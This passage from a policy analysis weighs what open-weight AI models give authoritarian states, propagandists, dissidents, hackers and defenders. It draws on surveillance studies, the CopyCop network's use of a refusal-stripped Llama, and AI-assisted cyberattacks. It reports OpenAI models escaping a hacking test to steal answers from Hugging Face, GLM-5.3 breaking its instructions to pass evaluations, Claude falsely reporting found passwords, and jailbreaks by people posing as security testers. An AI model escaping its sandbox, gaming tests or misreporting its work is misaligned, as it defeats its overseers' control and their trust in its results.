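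The public evidence of results is no better for American forces than for the PLA. Meta's list of uses, much like TRS's annual report, came from a company promoting its own product, and it included no measurements. Oracle's maintenance assistant and the PLA's translation software are both office tools that might save staff a good deal of time, but no one has published evidence that either changed how well an army fights.

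## Surveillance, censorship, propaganda and dissent

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined Chinese police purchases of facial recognition in the 2010s, before language models were much use, and found that the technology helped the government prevent protests. Nobody has published a good measure of whether AI helps an army fight, so this study is better evidence that a state can convert AI into power than anything public about the PLA. However, facial recognition differs from language models in ways that matter for the dispute about open weights.

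### Facial recognition and protest

Beraja and colleagues started with 9,267 local protests, demands and threats that a global news database recorded in China from 2014 to 2020. They matched these by place and date with government purchasing records, and identified contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, from a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

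When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Weather affects whether people go out to protest but gives police no other reason to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

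It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police bought the most AI where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how strongly protest-friendly weather increased unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. In their simplest version, the result was roughly

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S

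where S is how far a prefecture's stock of police AI is above the average, in standard deviations. With an average stock the effect is 0.92, and with one standard deviation more it is 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. Police who had bought high-resolution cameras as well reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that hospitals, schools and state banks had bought made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of competent local government.

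The size of the reduction is uncertain because the usual margin of error around the 0.23 estimate runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The unrest data also come from news reports in a country that censors its press, although Beraja and colleagues found similar levels of unrest in figures from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

Police demand for AI also benefited the companies that supplied it. Companies that won their first police contract after local unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one Chinese city can therefore help fund surveillance products that other governments buy. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that its AI industry depends mainly on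 repression.

China didn't need a foreign open release for surveillance. Its companies held the top four places in an American government ranking of facial-recognition software. Facial recognition also favours rulers, largely regardless of who owns the best model, because a government has identity photographs of nearly everyone, cameras in the streets and police who can act on a match. A protester has none of these and gains much less from identifying a stranger. Rulers have a less obvious advantage with language models, because censors and dissidents both have to read, translate and write.

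### Language models in police stations, courts and prisons

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how Chinese authorities have started using language models alongside older surveillance systems. It draws on purchasing documents, police announcements and state media.

| Institution | Model | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
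| Hangzhou's "City Brain", which combines city and police data | DeepSeek-R1 | Processing data |
| Police in Weiyuan County, Gansu | DeepSeek | Analysing suspects' movements and vehicles to help deploy officers |
| Shanghai prosecutors | Models trained on over 200,000 legal documents, then DeepSeek | Reviewing evidence and recommending sentences |
| Fujian's prison administration | DeepSeek | Profiling prisoners and predicting trends in their behaviour |
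| A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan | DeepSeek | Planning treatment and warning staff about changes in mood |
| 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts | Spark, from the Chinese company iFlyTek | Various legal work |

Every model named in the table is Chinese. Ryan and colleagues do not identify the models that Shanghai's prosecutors used before DeepSeek, so one of those may have been foreign. Even DeepSeek's release was probably not essential, since the 89 judicial bodies had Spark by October 2024, three months before R1 came out. Hangzhou's police system was also working long before the city added a language model. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that the system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

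Free weights may have made DeepSeek spread faster. Hangzhou announced that it had added R1 in February 2025, about a month after the release, and a poor county in Gansu had its own version that same month. Open weights are probably as convenient for a local police force as for a PLA contractor. But R1 was a Chinese release, so an American rule on weights could not have stopped it.

The court systems could do a lot of harm if they work as described. When Shanghai prosecutors disagree with their AI model's recommendation to charge someone, they have to explain why and fill in an approval form. An older Shanghai system helps officials decide whom to detain before trial. Defendants learn what it recommended, but not what data or method it used. AI can hardly raise the conviction rate, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and convicted 99.7% of defendants. It is more likely to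 make prosecutions faster and to discourage the occasional lenient prosecutor. Anhui province says its system cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70%.

Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of these capabilities may exist only in marketing. The Jamestown Foundation, which also looked at police use of DeepSeek in 2025, found that most applications were still pilots, in which police tested it for combining case records, writing incident reports and advising officers on the street. Jamestown says police mostly use it to draft documents, which is plausible, but its only source for this is a 2024 book that predates R1. Jamestown also describes police adding DeepSeek to video surveillance to analyse faces and crowds. R1 handles only text, so other software presumably processes the images.

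Document work can still be dangerous when the documents are about people. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), an advocacy group that funded the ASPI study, points to a Chinese police database that the New York Times found unsecured online. The database, apparently built for officials in the city of Zhangjiakou, held nearly 12,000 entries on foreigners and people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, including some journalists who had never been to the city. It combined passport details, phone numbers, finances and relationships with camera footage. HRF argues that AI could make such collections much easier to search. For example, an officer could ask in ordinary words who had met a certain journalist. A mid-sized language model could probably handle this. Outsiders don't know how the police have used the database.

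### Censorship and minority languages

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for censoring their users. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have developed AI systems to do this and sell them to smaller companies with the same duty. The software scans text, images, sound and video, blocks what it recognises as forbidden and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers. Tencent's system can also check workplace group chats and announcements.

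Human censors are still necessary because the software misses satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Communist Party considers sensitive. Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements for censors, all from 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen" and most often offered between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), which is low for office work in a Chinese city. The censors' corrections help improve the software, so the work may gradually require fewer people.

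Ryan and colleagues argue that open weights make it cheaper for Chinese companies and universities to fine-tune censorship tools and easier for them to adapt foreign models. This is probably true for small developers, but open weights seem to matter much less to the censorship system as a whole, because its largest suppliers train their own models. Even a government office that won't send data off its premises doesn't need an open model, since Baidu will install its commercial censorship software on a customer's own servers.

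A foreign release is most likely to have helped the Chinese state monitor minority languages. China's Uyghurs number about 12 million, its Tibetans and Mongolians about 6 million each and its ethnic Koreans 1.7 million, and some of them don't use their group's language. Companies have little reason to build good models for so few customers, and Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models do not handle these languages well enough for monitoring. The state therefore pays to develop its own. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing, established in 2023, develops models in all four languages and wants to use them in a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, judge how people feel about them and warn officials early. The laboratory also collects material from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas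 infrastructure programme, so the platform could be used against Uyghurs and Tibetans abroad.

Ryan and colleagues don't name the models the laboratory started from. A foreign open model that could already process some Uyghur would have been a useful base, and adapting it would be the same kind of fine-tuning that Bengio and colleagues list among the benefits of openness for minority languages. A Chinese open model such as Alibaba's Qwen might have served almost as well. The laboratory also needs large amounts of text, which no release of weights supplies, and it has set up a network of six regional universities to share language data. The state was working on minority-language software before good open models existed, and by 2020 a government translation bureau had produced speech-recognition and translation programs for seven languages. Companies were still advertising in 2025 for human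 censors who could read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests the automated systems were not yet good enough.

Poorer authoritarian states usually buy surveillance as a complete system. Beraja and colleagues counted 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. HRF reports that police in Islamabad have been discussing an expansion of their "Safe City" network, which already includes facial recognition and vehicle tracking. Street surveillance requires cameras, cables and a supplier to maintain them, none of which come with a downloaded language model. An open model could be more useful for monitoring social media in a local language that foreign suppliers neglect.

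### CopyCop

The clearest case of a hostile state benefiting from an American open model is a Russian propaganda network known as CopyCop or Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes how the network runs fake news websites to weaken support for Ukraine and discredit Western politicians. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites. He has support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. The US Treasury and the Washington Post have reported that the GRU helped pay for his AI servers.

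CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. At least 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted Germany's election and 35 imitated American local news. Others targeted Canada and Armenia, and a fake fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

Most articles on the sites are real news stories that a language model has rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant, which makes each site look like a working newspaper. The operators place invented stories among them, with forged documents, deepfake videos or actors playing whistleblowers. In July 2025, for instance, a site imitating the French public broadcaster claimed that France had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister. Pro-Russian influencers then spread the invented stories on social media.

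At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good AI models for amplifying Russian news and said that AI needed training "from the Russian perspective". He had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop was very likely running models on its own servers instead of relying on Western AI companies. It thinks the model was probably one of two variants of Meta's Llama 3 8B that other people had modified to remove refusals and posted online.

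Self-hosting is well supported, but the exact model is more of a guess. Dougan showed French television a script that started Ollama, a program for running models locally, and a login page for a similar program appeared on a website linked to him. One CopyCop article also included a stray sentence giving January 2023 as the model's knowledge limit, close to the March 2023 limit of Llama 3 8B. But models' statements about their own knowledge limits are often wrong, and Recorded Future chose the two variants partly because they were the most popular. Recorded Future also calls the base model Llama 3.1 in one place, though both variants have Llama 3 in their names.

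Self-hosting freed CopyCop from refusals and from monitoring by the provider. A commercial model might refuse to rewrite an article as propaganda, or might tone down the result, while an uncensored one will usually comply. A company such as OpenAI might notice that one customer was rewriting thousands of news stories, close the account and warn others.

The network accepted a much weaker model in exchange. Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer. CopyCop's model sometimes produced requests for clarification instead of text in the required format, and the operators published them. An "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. Recorded Future attributes these failures to the removal of refusals, which can make a model worse at following instructions. The model's small size may have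 contributed as much. The operators apparently cared more about quantity than careful editing.

CopyCop probably gained little from the release of Llama 3 in particular. Like the Iranian developers who built on Llama 3, it could have used a small model from Mistral or Alibaba instead. As a GRU-backed network, it could presumably also have used Russian models from Yandex or Sber. Its choice of Llama suggests that Llama was more convenient or wrote better English and French. If nobody had published small models, CopyCop would have had to use false accounts with Western companies, make do with Russian models or pay more people to write. Small open models as a group therefore spared it some expense and risk.

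Recorded Future says that CopyCop's stories regularly attract a lot of genuine engagement. They routinely reach the third or fourth category on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation spreads, and have reached the fifth. In the third category, a story has spread among several communities on several platforms. In the fourth, it has moved into other media, and in the fifth, celebrities or politicians have repeated it. This is a large reach for a covert network, but the scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed an opinion or a vote, and people who share a story may already have agreed with it. Recorded Future also sells tools for tracking such networks, so it has some incentive to present them as important.

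Llama probably contributed little to the stories that spread furthest. People invented the accusations, made the videos and arranged for influencers to share them. When Recorded Future examined the 35 American sites, only six had carried an invented story or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were just republishing rewritten news. Llama mainly let a small team fill hundreds of websites and add new languages cheaply.

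Those rewritten articles may also be meant for AI models, which learn from text on the internet and increasingly search it before answering. Dougan has spoken openly of trying to influence these models. The number of articles could matter for this purpose even if hardly anyone reads them. Recorded Future treats this as a serious risk but does not measure how often chatbots have repeated CopyCop's claims.

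### Private models for dissidents

The features of open models that help CopyCop could also help its opponents. A journalist who asks a hosted chatbot to translate a leaked document shows it to the company that runs the chatbot. That company may be subject to the government the document embarrasses. If the journalist runs an open model on their own computer, nobody else has to see the document. HRF makes this argument in a newsletter on AI and individual rights, which recommends tools for activists in repressive countries.

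Some of these tools run entirely on a personal computer. LM Studio lets beginners download and use open models, and SayIt reads documents aloud without sending them anywhere. HRF welcomed two small American models, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, because they give activists an alternative to Chinese ones. For harder work, it suggests using Kimi K3 through Tinfoil or PayPerQ, which encrypt requests. According to Tinfoil, even the company running the model cannot read them. PayPerQ needs no account and accepts Bitcoin, which helps people who can't safely use a bank card.

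HRF is fairly candid about the limits. Tinfoil users have to trust its encryption, which they would not need to do with a file kept at home, and Kimi K3 may repeat Chinese propaganda whoever hosts it. Local models also leave many of a dissident's usual problems unsolved. Police can still seize the computer, and writing an email with a private model does not make it safer to send.

It is hard to say how much dissidents use such models. HRF describes what activists could do but gives no example, even an anonymous one, of an activist who has used a private model. Some may have, since people hiding from the police have good reasons not to reveal their methods. It is reasonable to expect that these models help dissidents, but the evidence so far is clearly weaker than for CopyCop, whose websites, software and mistakes are public.

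### Why Beijing tolerates open models

The Chinese government has the power to stop its companies from publishing open-weight models, but it let DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot release theirs. It would have a strong reason to stop them if privately run models were a serious threat to authoritarian rule. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that officials are not much worried about dissidents with open models and are probably right.

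Webster's main reason is that writing a message is only the first step in organising opposition. People in China have to verify their identity, usually more than once, to get online and use the large platforms, and the authorities monitor what they post there. A dissident could write leaflets with a private model and still have no safe way to send them to large numbers of people. Webster adds that Chinese models have some political limits trained into their weights and that running the best ones can require millions of dollars of hardware. Webster thinks that discontent too widespread for the police to contain would threaten the Party with or without AI.

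The point about monitored platforms is convincing, because a language model would not have hidden the people whom police traced during the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues report that police traced protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, then visited them at home to warn them.

The other two reasons are weaker. CopyCop probably used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate content for its websites, so a dissident is unlikely to need Kimi K3 to write leaflets. Chinese models do have political limits. In ASPI's tests, they sometimes refused to describe sensitive photographs even when they ran on American servers. But further training can weaken such limits, as it did with Llama's refusals, and a dissident can also choose an American or French model.

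A private model may also answer questions that Chinese chatbots must refuse. A 2025 national standard requires models to decline at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects, and one set of test questions based on it includes how to plan a peaceful demonstration. An answer could help organisers, but many books contain the same information, and organisers would still need to invite participants.

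Webster and HRF can both be right, because HRF is mainly concerned with whether an individual journalist can work without being watched, and Webster with whether open models endanger Party rule. Webster's evidence about what officials think is indirect, since it comes from conversations with experts and from the government's decision not to act. Officials might see some danger in private models but accept it because open releases bring customers, investment and prestige.

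The Chinese government's advantage over its opponents comes mainly from controlling the cameras, identity records, platforms and police. Publishing a model, or withholding an American one, doesn't change who controls them. Open models could matter more to exiles, who can publish without passing Chinese identity checks, and to people in countries whose governments monitor the internet less thoroughly. Those governments also have less AI of their own, so they might gain more than Beijing from the same release.

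## Cyber attack and defence

A language model that can find flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. Supporters of open weights often argue that wide access favours defenders. The July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), says that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If the models are open, many teams can look for flaws and repair them. The letter admits that nobody controls weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but points out that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

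In the July post for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the opposite was "at least as likely". He gave an example from biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with easily available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines.

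Amodei objects to the idea that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories make a somewhat different claim, that defenders need comparable models, which could be true even if attackers gained more. Defenders could also get comparable models without open release, if the developers of closed models gave them access.

Amodei's pandemic example is also a poor guide to computer security. Vaccines have to be manufactured and given to millions of patients, whereas a software company can send out a fix in minutes. But hospitals put off updates and some old machines can't take them, so defence is slower than this suggests. A pandemic would probably kill people in Beijing as well as in Boston, so the example supports the argument about misuse better than the one about rivalry between states. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. Several organisations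 have now tested open models on hacking, but they have mostly measured how well the models attack.

### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills. AISI tested two Chinese open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

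One part of the evaluation was a set of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed only a technical background, while the hardest would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. The one it describes in most detail imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

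AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking. CAISI, the American testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two governments' testers therefore agree about GLM-5.2, the best open model of early summer, but outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed because AISI did its 2025 tests internally.

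Open models were cheaper too. AISI estimated what one long run on a simulated network cost at the developers' list prices.

| Model | Weights | Cost of one run | Progress on the company network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | about $85 | Opus 4.6 went further than GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | As far as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | Less far than Sonnet 4.5 |

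V4-Pro's $1.19 run got less far than the $85 one. But on short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro $0.28. An intelligence service attacking one ministry would hardly notice the difference. It matters more to a criminal trying thousands of targets, or to a volunteer checking a large body of free software for flaws.

### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the sudden improvement that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought in April. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August and withheld the weights for two weeks. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which had signed the industry letter, responded that open models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

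*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Vonk (2026) gives the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. In a test built around known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In another test, on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too close to show which is better, but GLM-5.3 is clearly far ahead of its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

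Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time, but the same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This way past GLM-5.3's safeguards matters mostly for amateurs, since a state agency could remove them by fine-tuning the model.

GLM-5.3 had approached the performance of a closed model that was already five months old. In Zhipu's own comparison with the newer Mythos 5, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). This is mildly good news for defenders, who need to find a flaw to fix it but don't always need a working attack. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven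 months earlier.

Other open models are much weaker at this. American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 was stronger overall than most models, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model is good at hacking.

### What the tests leave out

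AISI's simulated networks have no security staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that sets off alarms can therefore do well in the test and still fail against a bank that monitors its systems. However, the results may slightly understate what open models can do, because AISI didn't adapt its set-up to get the best from them.

Models can also cheat in evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed some multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, the model broke its instructions to reach the right answer. A real attacker wouldn't care how the model got in, but a score is misleading if the model used a shortcut that exists only in the test.

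None of these tests measures defence, which is a bigger gap for the dispute between Amodei and the signatories. They don't show whether a hospital using GLM-5.3 can repair its systems faster than a criminal using the same model can attack them. The best defensive figure comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen organisations before similar models were available to attackers. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This supports giving defenders early access to a closed model, but it isn't evidence about open release. Someone also has to fix the vulnerabilities and get users to install the patches.

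### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the internal systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Over a weekend, it stole passwords and other credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agent had done.

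Hugging Face first sent the records to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The provider's filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from hackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Self-hosting also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company.

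Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it published this account on 16 July. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from the company's test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. No hostile government was involved, and the attacking models were closed.

The case strongly supports the signatories' point that a defender may need a capable model that no provider can block, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers from open release. GLM-5.2 was useful because it processed material that the closed models rejected, and it will do the same for a hacker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get round its limits. The article also reports that Graphistry, an American software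 company, considered GLM-5.2 the first open model it could recommend for security work at close to frontier quality.

Providers of closed models could fix part of the problem by verifying security teams' identities and relaxing the filters for them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised choosing and testing a model for self-hosting before an emergency. This is easier for Hugging Face, which has AI specialists and plenty of chips, than for a town council.

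### The South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, hackers targeted at least nine South Korean banks. At least seven financial institutions suffered breaches that exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, including incomes and borrowing histories, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026).

AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the attacker used ARTEX, a network security testing program that a Chinese engineer had published earlier that year. ARTEX has to connect to a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and, to a lesser extent, GLM-5.3 and the closed American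 model Grok 4.6.

CrowdStrike published these findings on 7 October. The day before, Lambert had argued that the fear of GLM-5.3 was exaggerated because, more than a month after its weights came out, nobody had publicly linked it to a serious attack (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). CrowdStrike's report weakens that argument a little, though GLM-5.3 had only a supporting role and the attacker might have managed without it.

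It is also unclear whether open weights mattered. CrowdStrike's published findings don't establish whether the attacker ran DeepSeek on private hardware or used it through an online service, and only the first requires having the weights. The attacker also asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, which suggests they weren't very worried about being watched.

The case also reveals little about hostile states. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and it has not linked the attacks to any known group. Police were still trying to find out whether they were looking for one person or several, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). They may never find out, since investigators had not identified the attackers in 16 of 18 suspected overseas hacks of South Korean financial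 companies since 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026).

President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now use AI to hack easily without specialised skills. That may be true in general, but this attacker was perhaps not a beginner, since they asked Claude for help with a security researcher's résumé.

The banks could have downloaded the same DeepSeek and Zhipu models as the attacker. Some were already buying AI defences. The Korea Times (2026) had reported in July that Woori Financial Group was using an AI system that imitates friendly hackers to look for weaknesses. But *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) describes a sector whose protection had fallen behind. South Korean rules also require banks to separate their internal networks from outside ones,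 and regulators began to consider relaxing this requirement so that banks could use more AI in defence. An open model running inside a bank might fit the existing rules better than a hosted one. Equal access therefore did not give the banks equal use of the technology, at least in the cases that made the news, which leave out attacks that a bank's software stopped.

### State hackers use both kinds of model

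In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LameHug and linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group in Russia's GRU. LameHug used an open model, Alibaba's Qwen, to write commands for collecting information from infected computers, though its programmers could surely have written such commands themselves. It was one of the first known cases of malware that relied on a language model while it ran. LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers gave up the privacy they would have had by running the model on their own computers.

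In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation, in which a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded and Claude sometimes wrongly reported finding working passwords. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. The closed model was more useful to the attackers than Qwen was to LameHug's operators, but using it exposed their whole operation to an American company.

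By 2026 some attackers were relying mainly on open models. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign against governments, suppliers and financial systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. Analysts attribute it with high confidence to suspected Chinese state operators, who used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan the campaign and Claude Code to carry it out. The operators may not have used a Claude model, since users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, as the attacker in the South Korean case did.

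Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined another attacker, who used DeepSeek for nearly everything and Claude Code only to test connections. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026), a bulletin for security professionals, describes what appears to be the same campaign. An AI agent attacked 460 targets largely without human help and obtained access data from three. The success rate was below 1%, but the campaign took the attacker very little effort. The agent downloaded published methods for attacking the targets' software, so keeping that software up to date would probably have stopped much of this. Researchers know only that the attacker speaks Chinese, and have not publicly tied the campaign to the Chinese state.

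North Korea may have more to gain from open-weight models, because it has no large AI developer of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Kimsuky, a suspected North Korean espionage group, used ChatGPT in 2025 to make a fake South Korean military identity card for a phishing email. But the developer of a closed model can ban accounts. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that had asked for help with malicious software, according to its *Cyber Operation* (2025). The accounts' activity overlapped with an earlier campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea.

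In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky had set up several programs for running models on its own machines. Bonik Barta's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* explains that these could let the group search stolen documents without showing them to an outside company. Genians thinks Kimsuky is adapting existing AI rather than building models from scratch, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). This fits the formal delay model, in which a state with few other routes gains most from a release. But the discovery doesn't show how well the programs work, and North Korean hackers were already capable, with cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 that The Block puts at $2.02 billion.

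These cases suggest that state hackers gain more in privacy than in skill from using open models. As open models become more capable, hackers have to sacrifice less skill for that privacy.

### Whether democracies have more to protect

Much of a democracy's economy runs on internet-connected networks that private companies own, and no ministry can make every clinic and shipping firm install an update quickly. This gives attackers many ways in, although the variety of equipment also makes a single flaw less likely to disable all the networks.

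North Korea has few internet-dependent services to defend, so hacking tools can help it a great deal while exposing it to few new dangers. China is much more exposed, because hundreds of millions of people there pay for things by phone and its companies depend on the internet as heavily as American ones do. Hackers also target authoritarian governments, as the attacks on Taliban-ruled Afghanistan show.

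Democracies have many people who can help with defence, including staff at large security companies, university researchers and the volunteers who maintain free software. Most of them can publish a flaw without asking the government. Two of those companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, signed the industry letter. But these people don't work for every organisation that needs them. If South Korea's largest banks struggled to keep up, a small hospital probably will too. No one has measured whether democracies' extra defenders make up for their extra exposure.

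The benefits of defence also spread across borders, unlike those of attack. When an American volunteer uses GLM-5.3 to find and fix a flaw in a widely used program, the patch protects Russian and Danish banks alike. A Russian agency that finds the same flaw can keep it secret and use it only against Denmark. Wide access to such models could therefore make everyone's software safer over several years while still giving hostile agencies an advantage in the months before people install the patches.

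A developer gives up those months if it publishes its best model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos 5 in September, for example, North Korea, Russia and every criminal group with enough chips would have had a better hacking model than GLM-5.3. The organisations that Anthropic trusts with Mythos 5 would have gained almost nothing.

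## What democracies gain from capable open models

The July industry letter that Microsoft published is mostly about the economy, with only a paragraph or so on cyber defence. Other supporters of open weights say that open models also make allies less dependent on Washington, spread democratic values abroad and stop a few companies or officials from controlling AI at home.

### Cheaper and wider use

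The signatories argue that a start-up, university or hospital can build on a published model without paying to train one or paying a frontier company's price for every task. It can use the best closed models for its hardest problems and small, specialised models for the rest. The signatories also expect prices to fall, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same open model, and the developers of closed models have to compete with it. Customers who change supplier can take their data and their fine-tuned model with them.

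More than 250 organisations signed the letter, and many of them sell products or services that people need to use a model. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent them out, and Together AI and Fireworks AI run open models for paying customers. All of these companies gain if models become cheap and people use them more. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify presumably want lower bills. Mozilla also signed, as did Lambert's publication Interconnects, and both publish research on open models. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI income from closed models, so their support is a little more surprising, but signing committed them only to opposing restrictions.

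The letter includes no figures on prices, productivity or use. The British government's hacking tests are better evidence that some open models are cheap, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost far less than Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. The tests don't show how much open release lowered prices, because a cheap model can also be closed. Measuring that would require comparing what customers pay for similar models with and without an open competitor.

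The benefit to research is clearer. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work in which researchers used open models to find weaknesses in safeguards, run models faster and fine-tune them more cheaply. DeepSeek explained how its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text. This saves a great deal of computing, and any laboratory could copy the method.

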